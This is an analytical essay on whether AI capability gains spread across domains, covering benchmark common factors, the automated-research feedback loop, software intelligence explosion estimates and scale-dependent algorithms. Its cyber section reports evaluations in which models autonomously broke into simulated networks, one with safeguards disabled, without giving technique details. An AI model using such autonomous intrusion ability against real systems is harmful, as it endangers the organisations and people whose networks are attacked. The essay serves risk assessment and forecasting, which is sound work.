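METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them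 useful.

Even code and mathematics don't always improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives each subject its own index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a record score of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. It led on the general index, 166 to 164.

### Do benchmark scores share one factor?

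Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Principal component analysis summarises such a pattern by finding the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If every pair among K benchmarks has a correlation of r, this first component accounts for a share of

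(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81 per cent. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a share of 79 per cent on a leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.79. The leaderboard data covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

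A single score is therefore a good but incomplete summary of how language models differ on these tests. Zhu predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. On four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, the average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 81 per cent. The three-factor version did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a single capability score, also says that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

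The common factor may have weakened as developers began to train models for reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence.

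A common factor can also appear without any common ability. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and separate teams work on its chess and its translation. If chess scores rise by 10 points a year and translation scores by 5, the two have a correlation of 1, even if the teams share no methods. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the data were also compatible with no fall.

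Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the common factor, both of which would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, many tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

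Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, smaller component. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most are Claude models, and their developer, Anthropic, had focused on coding agents. A test of something unusual that no developer had trained for would provide better evidence, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

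None of these analyses included a protein model, a weather model or a robot controller. A common factor among language models shows at most that improving them helps with many tasks people give them, not that the same methods would improve a model trained on other kinds of data.

### The feedback-loop argument

The argument that automated AI research would soon raise every capability has three premises:

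1. AI systems can do much of the work of AI research.
2. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and this research improves software fast enough to keep the loop going.
3. The improvements raise capabilities in every domain, including dangerous ones.

AI systems already seem to speed up research at leading laboratories. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, enough by itself to make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would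 prevent further acceleration.

However, the evidence for this doubling includes Anthropic's progress on the ECI, in which programming and mathematics play a large part. This evidence gives much stronger support to the premise that AI speeds up work on language models than to the premise that every domain benefits.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research, so that the pace of research rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take:

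| Returns, r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which people call a software intelligence explosion, and continues but slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI's essay on software progress reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Some are based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. If it falls 10-fold instead, r would be about twice as high for the same research effort, since log 10 / log 3 is about 2.1.

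This simple model assumes that a million virtual researchers get a million times as much done as one. Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work could limit progress even after full automation. Research also needs compute for experiments, which adding researchers doesn't increase.

### Three ways for gains to spread

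If AI systems make language models much more efficient, other domains could benefit in three ways. Researchers could reuse the methods in those domains, a general model could do the domains' tasks, or automated researchers could develop new methods for them. Only reusing methods requires compute-equivalent gains to be similar across domains.

There is good evidence that researchers can reuse methods across domains, since Transformers, diffusion and Adam work on many kinds of data. But the gains vary in size, and researchers had to redesign many of the methods for new domains. Recent progress in language models has also come in large part from training on answers that a program can check, while checking an answer in biology often requires a laboratory experiment. A direct test would apply the same innovations to well-tuned baselines in several domains and compare the gains.

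A general model needs no such similarity. It can learn about another field from text and use that field's software, so a better language model may also be more useful to chemists, even if none of the methods behind it would improve a model trained on molecules. The relevant evidence is how general models perform on the domain's own tasks. The strong common factor in benchmark scores is encouraging, but benchmark results can be misleading about real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for Epoch AI's employees.

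Automated researchers could help in a domain even if general models were bad at its tasks and no existing method carried over, as long as their research skills were general. Many of those skills, such as writing code, running experiments and finding errors, are useful in any field where a computer can test the results. But so far agents have mostly recombined known techniques, and METR found them weak at tasks that need judgement. In fields that lack data, even excellent researchers would have to wait for new measurements.

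Doubts that effective compute is general are therefore a good reason not to use one number to forecast protein or weather models. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the risk itself, because a capability can become dangerous without any method transfer. Anyone who expects all capabilities to rise together needs evidence for at least one route to progress in each domain that worries them, because success in one domain is only limited evidence about another.

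### Cyberattacks and laboratory biology

Hacking is the clearest case of general models becoming dangerous in a specialised field. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on tasks in simulated company networks. One network, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to take over. In early tests, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

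The December 2026 test was much harder. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and no one had deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

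The result shows an ability close to what OpenAI calls "Critical", which includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Users of the public version might still not be able to break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

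GPT-6.2 Astra is a general model that also writes code and does mathematics. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, rather than of training for that purpose. Similar trends in cyber and software tasks support this view. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software implied a doubling every 4.2 months over the same period. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the cyber trend.

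But hacking is closely related to programming, so success there is only modest evidence that gains spread to distant fields. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and a program can check immediately whether an attack worked. A developer can run thousands of simulated attacks in parallel. In the invented example above, hacking would probably be in the same column as code.

The AI Security Institute also studies what models can do in biology. A general model can read papers, plan experiments and help a person find out why one failed, and these abilities could improve along with its other language skills. But growing cells and measuring what happens to them takes physical work and often days or weeks. More effective compute for code doesn't produce those measurements, and the best entries in the 2026 contest on predicting cell responses relied heavily on existing measurements.

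This contrast means that a rise in a general index, or in hacking ability, can't replace direct tests of what models enable people to do in a laboratory. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar point about its own results, which come mainly from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The contrast doesn't make biology safe, because a general agent can run specialised protein models, and advice alone may be enough to help someone who already has a laboratory.

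### Scale-dependence and the software intelligence explosion

Domains may also benefit unequally because some gains depend on scale. If a method's gain grows with the square root of compute, a field whose training runs use 1/10,000 as much compute gets 1/100 of the gain.

Scale-dependence also affects the argument that better software alone could drive an explosion. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured software progress to a few changes that became more valuable as training runs grew, whereas most models of such an explosion assume that progress comes from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. Epoch AI's essay argues that earlier estimates of r may therefore be too high, because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. With a fixed number of chips, those gains would largely stop.

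The same essay gives reasons to doubt that this bottleneck would prevent an explosion. Automated researchers might find many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that yield large gains without more compute. Better training data and better tasks for reinforcement learning may also depend less on scale. The author now thinks an explosion is less likely but still possible, and gives a roughly 15 per cent chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within one year.

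*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, extrapolates from Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much more slowly efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. With compute growing as it actually did, the estimated gain between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

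The extrapolation may understate the effect. It assumes that mixtures of experts double efficiency at any scale, but Forethought cites studies that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. Nobody has measured as well whether the gains from reinforcement learning on checkable answers depend on scale, but Forethought thinks they probably do, because small models rarely succeed often enough to learn.

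Yet scale-dependence can make an explosion more likely. If new algorithms become useful only above certain levels of compute, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at higher levels. An explosion that began when laboratories could train with 10³² FLOP might draw on many algorithms that don't help at 10²⁷. Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. Even a badly made first version of a method with a 100-fold advantage will beat a well-tuned baseline, whereas a 10 per cent advantage is easy to miss.

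Which effect matters more depends on when AI systems take over the research. If that happens soon and the number of chips then stays fixed, the slower historical rate at fixed compute is the better guide. If laboratories first make their training runs many times larger, the range of possible discoveries could be much wider. For the same reason, Forethought argues that a limit on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than earlier estimates implied. Trying to slow algorithmic research while compute keeps growing would be less effective, because the most valuable methods would become easier to find.
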